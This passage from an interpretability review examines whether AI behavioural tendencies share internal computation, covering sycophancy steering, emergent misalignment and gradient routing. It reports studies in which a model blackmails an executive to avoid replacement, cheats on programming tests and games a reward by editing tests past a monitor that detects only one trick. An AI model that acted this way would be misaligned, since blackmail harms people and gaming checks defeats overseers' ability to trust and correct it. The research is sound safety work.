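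Researchers can also measure the angle between two directions. They usually report its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a residual stream with 3,584 activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.2 suggests that two directions have something in common. But the angle can change from layer to layer and depends on the examples used to find the directions. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that hardly any of its training examples were warm without also being sycophantic, or telling users what they wanted to hear. A "warmth" direction found from such examples probably contains some sycophancy.

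The most direct test of causal separability is to steer one behaviour and measure the side effects on another. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does this for every pair in a set of behaviours, and points out that a side effect can only appear where the other behaviour has an opportunity to occur. A large side effect can come from the steering vector rather than from shared parts of the network. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that vectors for three behaviours each contained a similar, but not identical, component that made the model less safe.

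Counting shared components is the oldest way to measure overlap. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied two tasks: identifying who received something in a sentence about two people, and naming the colour of an object in a list. Their interventions on attention heads suggested that the tasks shared some steps. Later work, summarised in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), found that the circuit for the first task also handles reworded prompts, with some extra connections. However, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, showed why a high overlap score can mislead. They used an automated method to find a circuit for the first task. It contained at least 90 per cent of the components that other researchers had identified by hand, yet on its own it reproduced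 none of the model's performance. A similar circuit for a number-comparison task reproduced 51 per cent. A few missing parts or wrong connections can break a mechanism, so two circuits may share most of their parts and still work differently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) makes the same point, citing Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for different tasks overlap substantially.

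### Kinds of sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In the first case, a model may agree with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. The researchers used only questions that the model could answer, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently.

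In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, and only later layers seem to distinguish the two kinds. A researcher who looked at only one layer could conclude that the two kinds of agreement were one tendency or two, depending on the layer.

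Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered each behaviour. The table gives the average effects across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
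| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These side effects are small, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering could only raise agreement with false claims and lower agreement with true ones. A single mechanism controlling agreement would have produced the same pattern. Strengthening it would raise agreement with false claims while agreement with true ones stayed at its maximum, and weakening it would lower agreement with true claims while agreement with false ones stayed near zero.

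On a harder set of questions, the unsteered model accepted the user's misinformation in about half of its answers, which left more room for steering to change its behaviour. Steering agreement with false claims changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the same ratio for agreement with true claims was 2.9. Steering remained selective after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for the other two behaviours. There is strong evidence that praise is separate from agreement, and more moderate evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other.

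Results for one model may not carry over to another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on matters of fact with giving in on matters of opinion. They looked for what cognitive scientists call a double dissociation, in which each of two processes can be impaired while the other stays intact. For each kind of sycophancy, they made a steering vector and trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers, then tested both on the other kind. In the table, a probe score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

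| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe score on facts: trained on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| Probe score on opinions: trained on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Range of sycophancy about facts: own vector / other vector | 63 to 82 points with either | 22 / 11 points |
| Range of sycophancy about opinions: own vector / other vector | 63 to 82 points with either | 59 / 19 points |

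All three kinds of evidence suggest one tendency in Gemma and two in Llama. The same pair of behaviours can therefore share a direction in one network and have largely separate directions in another. Someone who saw only the models' answers would have no reason to expect this difference. In Llama, applying the two vectors separately reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a single combined vector.

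### Shared judgements and separate responses

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of shared components. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect opinions about trivia. In each model, the two rankings shared between 40 and 87 per cent of their top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, they shared 13 of the top 15, compared with about one expected by chance.

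Chance is a weak baseline, however. Even tasks involving sentiment or topic, which should have little to do with sycophancy, shared four to seven times as many top heads with it as chance would predict, probably because some heads are active whatever the task. The overlap between sycophancy and judging statements was well above this level, and it fell to 5 of 15 when Pandey used a task that didn't involve correctness.

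Both rankings compare something true with something false, so the shared heads may simply detect errors. Pandey's intervention on Gemma-2-2B supports this reading. Silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally makes the model less likely to agree. Like the mouse's cheese-tracking channels, they may supply a belief to several tendencies without being a motive themselves. The nearly unchanged accuracy also shows that a head can rank near the top for a task that the model can do without it.

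Agreement about opinions involved many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14. By comparison, the directions for sycophancy and for judging statements had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 at individual heads. Silencing the shared heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement about opinions. The same heads sent different signals, much like the two neurons in the donut network when the arrows are at right angles.

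Research on refusal has found a similar division between judging a request harmful and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of a user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply cluster by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness direction can cause a refusal, which is expected if the judgement influences the response. But in a task designed to distinguish the two, steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects.

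Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared abandoning a correct answer because the user objects with correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. In four models with three to eight billion parameters, the two responses shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most important neurons on one set of questions, and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads. The cosine between the directions for the two responses was typically about 0.6. Training that reduced one response often reduced the other too.

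Part of this overlap may arise because the researchers compared activations after a user's follow-up message with activations when there was no follow-up. Any effect of simply receiving a second message, whether or not it contained evidence, would appear in both directions. Comparing each message with an irrelevant follow-up would remove this effect. This is less of a problem for the lists of components, because a component ranked highly only if it influenced the choice between the right and wrong answers.

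Ma and colleagues also tried making the directions perpendicular by removing from each the part it shared with the other. Before this change, 5 of 36 steering settings helped the model respond to evidence without making it give in more often. Afterwards, 10 did, which was still a minority.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

The angle between two directions is a poor guide to the side effects of steering along one of them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.60 between directions for nervousness and carelessness, yet steering nervousness changed carelessness only 18 per cent as much as nervousness. Perpendicular directions would have no side effects on each other if only the angle mattered, but in Baez and colleagues' experiment on Llama, the vector for sycophancy about facts shifted sycophancy about opinions by 19 points even though the vectors for the two were almost perpendicular.

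Two perpendicular directions are independent only at the layer where researchers measure them. Suppose hunger and approval have perpendicular directions in the donut-eater's network. Removing approval at that layer doesn't change the hunger reading there. But the next layer may have a neuron that adds hunger and approval, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. If its output is then added to both directions, as can happen in a residual stream, the two motives strengthen each other.

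| Hunger before | Approval before | Neuron's output | Hunger after | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing approval before this layer reduces the later reading of hunger from 2 to 1 when both motives are present, but changes nothing when only hunger is present. A researcher who tested the motives one at a time would miss this interaction.

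Removing one tendency can also affect another because language models rescale the residual stream before a layer uses it. In a simplified version, the network divides the activations by the length of the whole vector. If hunger is 3 and approval is 4, the length is 5 and the next layer receives a hunger of 0.6. Without approval, the length is 3 and the next layer receives a hunger of 1. Hunger appears stronger even though the intervention did not act on its direction.

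In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied two directions that control refusal in the model Gemma 2 2B. The first was based on averages, and they used optimisation to find the second, which was perpendicular to the first. When they removed either direction while the model read 128 harmful requests, the other became weaker in later layers.

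They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions, μ and λ, meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer under study. If x is a layer's normal activation vector and x′ is the vector after ablating μ, then cos(x, λ) = cos(x′, λ), and the same holds with μ and λ exchanged. This standard accounts for both the linear and the nonlinear effects of an ablation as it passes through the network.

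Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for breaking this rule and found several directions that influenced refusal but barely affected one another. A tendency with a single name, such as refusal, can therefore have several nearly independent parts.

The standard is useful but isn't a complete test of whether motives are distinct. Two independent directions can still affect the same behaviour, as these do. And if hunger normally makes company more appealing, hunger and approval would fail the test even if each had its own neurons. The result also depends on the inputs, which here were harmful requests, and on measuring only the last position in each request.

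*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing personality directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, possibly because it removed some shared meaning that the traits rely on.

### Values with a common part

A model may express a value such as benevolence without being asked ("intrinsic") or because its instructions tell it to ("prompted"). In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the two kinds of expression use the same mechanisms. Using about 26,000 real user questions, they found an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction for each of ten values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The two directions partly overlapped for every value.

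The researchers then subtracted from each direction its component along the other. The table shows how much steering with the full and reduced directions increased the expression of a value in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Direction | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Open-ended answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, full | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | 0.47 | 0.48 |
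| Prompted, full | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | 1.62 | 0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the intrinsic direction's effect depended mostly on the shared part, while the prompted direction kept most of its effect when that part was removed. In open-ended answers, both directions lost about half their effect. Some of the loss may occur because subtracting part of a vector makes it shorter. The reduced directions could also still act through the same mechanism in later layers, so their remaining effect doesn't prove that they use separate mechanisms.

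Much of what was unique to the prompted directions was common to all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48 among the differences between prompted and intrinsic directions. Adding the average difference also made the model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations. Han and colleagues concluded that a prompt adds a general tendency to follow instructions, as well as the content of the value. Prompted wishes for security and excitement would then share this tendency, which is unrelated to either value.

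*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with five vectors for five traits, including persistence, deference and tool use. All five mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less. The persistence vector raised the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and the measure of persistence by only 0.52. But the vectors weren't interchangeable. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of the model's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88 per cent were web searches. The five traits seem to share one large influence and differ in smaller ones.

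### One emotion vector, several behaviours

Tendencies can also share computation before they become active. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. They then used the model's activations on the stories to find a vector for each emotion.

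In one test, an early version of the model played a company's assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, scaled to 5 per cent of the residual stream's usual length, raised the rate to 72 per cent. Adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent.

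The same vectors changed how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they added it. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65 per cent when they subtracted it to about 10 per cent when they added it.

Blackmail and cheating on tests therefore share at least one influence, although they have little in common as actions. Adding the "calm" vector reduced both but made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

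This doesn't make blackmail and cheating a single tendency. A party can activate both hunger and a wish for approval, and these are still separate motives. The emotion vectors may work more like a context, such as the party, than like motives. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state of the character the model is playing. Steering with "desperate" may make the model process its situation as desperate, which could then activate several tendencies.

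### From tendencies to shards

None of these studies establishes that a tendency is a shard, because the researchers defined tendencies by what the models wrote, not by reinforcement history. Language models first learn to predict human text, and developers usually add training with rewards or human preferences later. Some of the shared parts seem to predate that later training. Pandey found that sycophancy and judging statements shared 7 of their top 15 heads in a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had only learned to predict text, and Sofroniew and colleagues think their model acquired its emotion vectors largely by learning to predict text. Reward may have strengthened tendencies that already shared parts, or led new tendencies to use existing parts.

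The common-origin test could also give a different result from the steering experiments. Earlier research cited by Ma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings. If raters rewarded praise and agreement in the same answers, the two tendencies could belong to one shard under the common-origin test, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues steered them separately. The studies can't rule this out because none of them recorded which rewards strengthened which tendency.

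## What happens to other tendencies when one is trained

Researchers can use training to test whether two tendencies share computation, without finding directions first. They train one tendency, leave the other out of the training data, and check whether it changes too. If it does, the two are coupled somewhere in the network. This test is closer to Pope and Turner's definition than steering is, because the researchers know which events strengthened the first tendency.

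However, two motives can be coupled without having much in common. Suppose the donut-eater earns sugar rewards while she is alone, so only hunger is active. The rewards may strengthen her walking circuit, and she will then also walk more readily towards donuts when she wants approval. The two motives would be coupled only through the movements they share.

Some coupling is probably normal in any network that learns many things. *MorphAct* (2026) describes a one-step version of the test on a network that controls robots. The researchers updated the network once for each of 65 tasks and measured its error on the other 64, restoring the original parameters before the next update. Every update reduced the error on its own task, by 2.4 per cent on average, but also increased it on other tasks, typically 32 of the 64. So a change in a second tendency is more informative if it goes in a consistent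 direction and a matched control doesn't produce it.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

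*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in the original experiment gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. In their main control, they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model also seems to have learned from what the examples implied about their writer's intentions.

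Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, they fine-tuned models on either wrong or correct answers, and only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

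Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which is closer to the training that shard theory describes. A grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on written answers might pass on the attitude of the model that wrote them, but a reward is a single number and carries much less information. Wang and colleagues inferred that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

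The effect isn't universal. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and versions trained on educational code did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found effects ranging from large to almost none, with the two newest models changing least. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because its unusual architecture limited which parts of the model the fine-tuning could change.

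### What different datasets change in common

If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice both make a model broadly misaligned, they may do so by changing the same thing. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

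*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tests whether the models also use the same attention heads. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each head moved the activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. The table shows how often the copies gave misaligned answers before and after the researchers replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the original model.

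| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Five random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is better evidence that the heads have the same function in each copy than the overlap in components alone. But the test used only nine questions, and all three copies started from the same model, which may already have had heads suited to this function.

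Nadaf looked for a common part before any fine-tuning. The model read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four domains, including code and medicine. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

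When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45 per cent of its answers misaligned. But removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the experiment did not separate the narrow tendency from the broad one.

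There is less evidence of a common subspace in the parameters. Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, and misalignment stayed at 26.6 per cent. He then built a second subspace from the weight changes in three misaligned models and stopped new fine-tuning from changing the weights along it. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than blocking a random subspace did, but the rate of misaligned answers only fell from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. Restricting the weights may work less well than removing directions from the activations because many combinations of weights can produce the same activation direction. Removing the direction blocks all of them, while restricting the weights may leave other combinations that still produce it.

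The common part also seems to be active outside the training domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in experiments with synthetic data, that misalignment spread further between domains on tasks the model had learned well. It suggests that these tasks may rely on computation shared across domains. If so, two tendencies could become more tightly coupled as a network improves.

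### One disposition or several

These results fit two descriptions. Fine-tuning may strengthen a single disposition to misbehave, which shows up as deception in one situation and dangerous advice in another. Or the model may have several dispositions that use the same part of the network, and fine-tuning may change that part. In either case, removing the common direction would reduce every kind of misbehaviour.

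The two descriptions differ on whether the kinds of misbehaviour can change separately. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds with questions from outside each model's training domain. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for four models and four behaviours.

| Model | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Discrimination |
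|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose while the other three behaviours hardly changed. This pattern suggests several dispositions, but a single disposition could also produce it if some behaviours need that disposition to be stronger than others do. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46 to 70 per cent, so strengthening the disposition slightly might have been enough to increase it.

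A single disposition that varies in strength is a harder explanation to defend when one model shows more of one behaviour but less of another. Gemma-3-12B, for example, became more deceptive than Qwen3-8B but less sycophantic. However, each behaviour may require a stronger disposition in one model than in the other, so the best comparison is between different fine-tunes of one model. Wang and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while versions trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. This favours several dispositions over one, though the comparison rests partly on the researchers' reading of the answers.

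Wang and colleagues also found internal differences. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined, which supports the idea of a common part. But steering with it increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while steering with an entry for sarcasm could cause factual errors. Different datasets activated different combinations of the ten.

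Reversing the misalignment partly separated the narrow tendency to write insecure code from the broad misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the broad misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

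Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many characters while it learns to predict text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. These characters also do other bad things. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The character may be a context that activates several tendencies at once, like the "desperate" vector in Claude. The evidence therefore fits several dispositions with a shared part better than it fits a single disposition.

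The common-origin test gives a different result. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the same rewards for wrong answers strengthened every tendency that later appeared. Under Pope and Turner's definition, bad car advice and advice to rob a bank would arguably belong to one shard, even though training never rewarded advice to rob a bank.

### How few parameters reinforcement learning changes

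Training one tendency might affect others less if each round of training changed only a few parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters had changed by no more than 0.00001. After ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, only 6 to 15 per cent had changed so little.

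Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training but allowed only the parameters that had changed the first time to change again. Training this small part of the network was enough to produce models that performed at least as well as those from the first run and had the same values for more than 90 per cent of their parameters.

The comparison doesn't show that each tendency has its own parameters. It covers a whole training run, which may have strengthened many tendencies, and it doesn't show which change contributed to which tendency. The changes were also spread over nearly every part of the network. Finding out whether different training changes different parameters requires comparing runs. The table shows how many of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in another.

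| What differed between runs A and B | Share of A's changes also in B (by chance) | Share of B's changes also in A (by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

Training on different data changed many of the same parameters, which we would not expect if each tendency had its own.

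Part of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. These models store parameters in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding removes any update smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's size, and reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps. With a step of 0.000003, a single update would usually not change a parameter larger than about 0.0008. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined the more precise copy of the parameters that the training software keeps, and found that in one run an update left only 0.54 per cent of the parameters in that copy unchanged.

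Reinforcement learning still changes fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning when researchers allow for the number format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36 to 92 per cent of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after fine-tuning on written answers. The model also uses the rounded parameters to produce its answers, so a change lost to rounding has no effect until later changes add to it. But rounding may explain some of the overlap between runs, because changes to small parameters are the most likely to survive it, and two runs from the same model start with the same small parameters. A fairer estimate of the overlap expected by chance would compare parameters of similar size.

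Even a truly sparse update would not isolate a tendency, because behaviour also depends on the parameters that stay the same. If reward changed a single weight between the pleasure readout and the walking circuit, pleasure would still use the same two neurons as hunger and approval. A small change can also have a broad effect. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a minimal addition to a single weight matrix caused emergent misalignment.

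### Confining a tendency to chosen parameters

Researchers can also force two tendencies into different parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for choosing which parts of a network learn from which examples.

In ordinary training, the network processes an example and produces an output. The training software then works backwards from the result to find the gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change to improve the output. Gradient routing changes only the second step. Each example comes with a mask, usually a list of ones and zeros, for certain units. A one lets the gradient pass back through a unit, and a zero blocks it.

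If a is a unit's activation and m is its mask, the software replaces a with m × a + (1 − m) × a*, where a* has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The result equals a, so the mask doesn't change the network's output for the example. The unit learns normally when m = 1, but when m = 0 the example can't change the weights that feed into the unit, at least through that unit. It may still change later weights that act on the unit's output, unless those are masked too.

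For the donut-eater, a researcher could reserve one group of neurons for hunger and another for approval. When sugar brings a reward, the mask blocks updates to the approval neurons, and when praise brings a reward, it blocks updates to the hunger neurons. Both groups still influence every step she takes. After training, the researcher can remove the approval neurons and see whether she still seeks food.

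Cloud and colleagues tried something similar with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. An episode ended when the agent reached either of two squares, a diamond or a ghost, or after 32 steps. The agent had two modules, called experts, and a gate that determined how much each contributed to the agent's moves. On the episodes where the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they updated only the expert for that square and trained the gate to use it. On the other episodes, they updated the whole network normally.

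After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond expert. The agent then headed for diamonds, even when the researchers could not have seen which square it reached. When they could check 5 per cent of squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. An agent trained with ordinary penalties for reaching a ghost learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see the result and to go to nearby ones when they couldn't.

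Unlike in the maze studies, the agent in this experiment learned to reach two objects in separate episodes and often had to choose between them. But the researchers built the two experts and decided what each one learned, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary network would have organized the two pursuits.

The method also works in much larger networks. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles for which it had to return a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by making the test accept anything, deleting the rule that each number be used once, or changing the puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind.

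Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. When the monitor detected cheating in an attempt, only the forget adapter learned from it, at double strength. Both adapters learned from all other attempts. The retain adapter also trained alone on programming problems that offered no way to cheat. After training, the researchers removed the forget adapter.

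| Model | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26% |
| Both adapters learn from everything, then one removed | About 22% |
| Gradient routing, before removal | Up to 38% |
| Gradient routing, after removal | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped making the test accept anything and instead deleted the rule about using each number once. With gradient routing, it ended up cheating less than it had at the start, and it still solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles on a version that didn't allow cheating.

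### What routing costs and what leaks

The part of a network that researchers set aside for learning one thing can also learn related things. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that it could learn to predict the word "California" only through one activation in the residual stream. The same activation came to represent Oregon, Texas and Florida, although the researchers had not routed those words to it. They call this absorption. Once a unit has learned something useful for a routed example, it also helps with related examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

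Absorption helps when researchers can label only some examples of a tendency, but it also means that what counts as the same tendency depends partly on the network. In the cheating experiment, the forget adapter learned more than the cheating it was trained on. On a different set of programming problems, the model with both adapters cheated 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training, mostly by copying the expected answers into its code. The number puzzles could not have taught it to do this. Removing the forget adapter reduced the rate to 10 per cent. The two ways of cheating were therefore coupled, and the coupling depended on parameters the researchers could remove. Ward and colleagues caution that they have only weak evidence that absorption explains their results.

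Useful abilities can end up in the part of a network that researchers intend to remove. Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates from 20 virology-related words to a small part of a 700-million-parameter model. Removing that part increased the model's error by about 1.7 on biological text and about 1.9 on general text. A little retraining reversed most of the increase on general text. After some retraining on biological text as well, error remained 0.18 higher on biological text and 0.03 higher on general text.

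Ward and colleagues had the same problem because honest attempts updated both adapters, so some puzzle-solving skill may have ended up in the adapter they removed. They limited the damage by also training the retain adapter alone. In six simpler environments, skipping this extra training reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two and to below the starting level in a third. Routing also can't preserve an ability that the model never practises. In one environment, the model cheated on every problem, so it had no honest attempts to learn from.

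Gradient routing shows that a network can keep two tendencies largely in separate parameters, but some of the controls suggest that it often wouldn't do so by itself. When both adapters learned from all the data, removing one still left the model cheating on about 22 per cent of attempts, so the adapters had not divided cheating and honest work between them. Cloud and colleagues also found that a network trained to compress and reconstruct images of only five of the ten digits learned features that also worked for the other five. However, these controls test only the divisions that the researchers chose. Ordinary training could still have separated cheating from honest work in some other way, such as along different directions across both adapters.

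## How many shards a network has

In the gradient routing experiments, the researchers decided in advance how many tendencies to separate and gave each its own parameters. Nobody makes that decision in ordinary training, so anyone who wants to count a network's shards has to divide the network after training. Even a layer with four weights can be divided in ways that give different counts.

### Four weights, several counts

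Suppose the last layer of the donut-eater's network receives two features: how prominent a donut is in the picture, and how prominent her friends are. It uses these to compute a score for walking to the donut and a score for walking to her friends. Staying put always scores 0, so if both scores rise together, they rise relative to staying put.

The layer's weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The donut score is twice the donut feature plus the friends feature, and the friends score is the donut feature plus twice the friends feature. Each feature also raises the other action's score, perhaps because the friends usually stood near the donuts during training.

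A rank-one matrix computes one combination of features and adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the scores. If we write W as a sum of rank-one matrices, each one is a candidate shard. The table shows four ways to write this sum.

| How to divide W | Terms |
|---|---|
| By action | (2, 1; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 1, 2) |
| By feature | (2, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 2) |
| By eigenvector | (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5) |
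| Into private and common parts | (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1) + (1, 1; 1, 1) |

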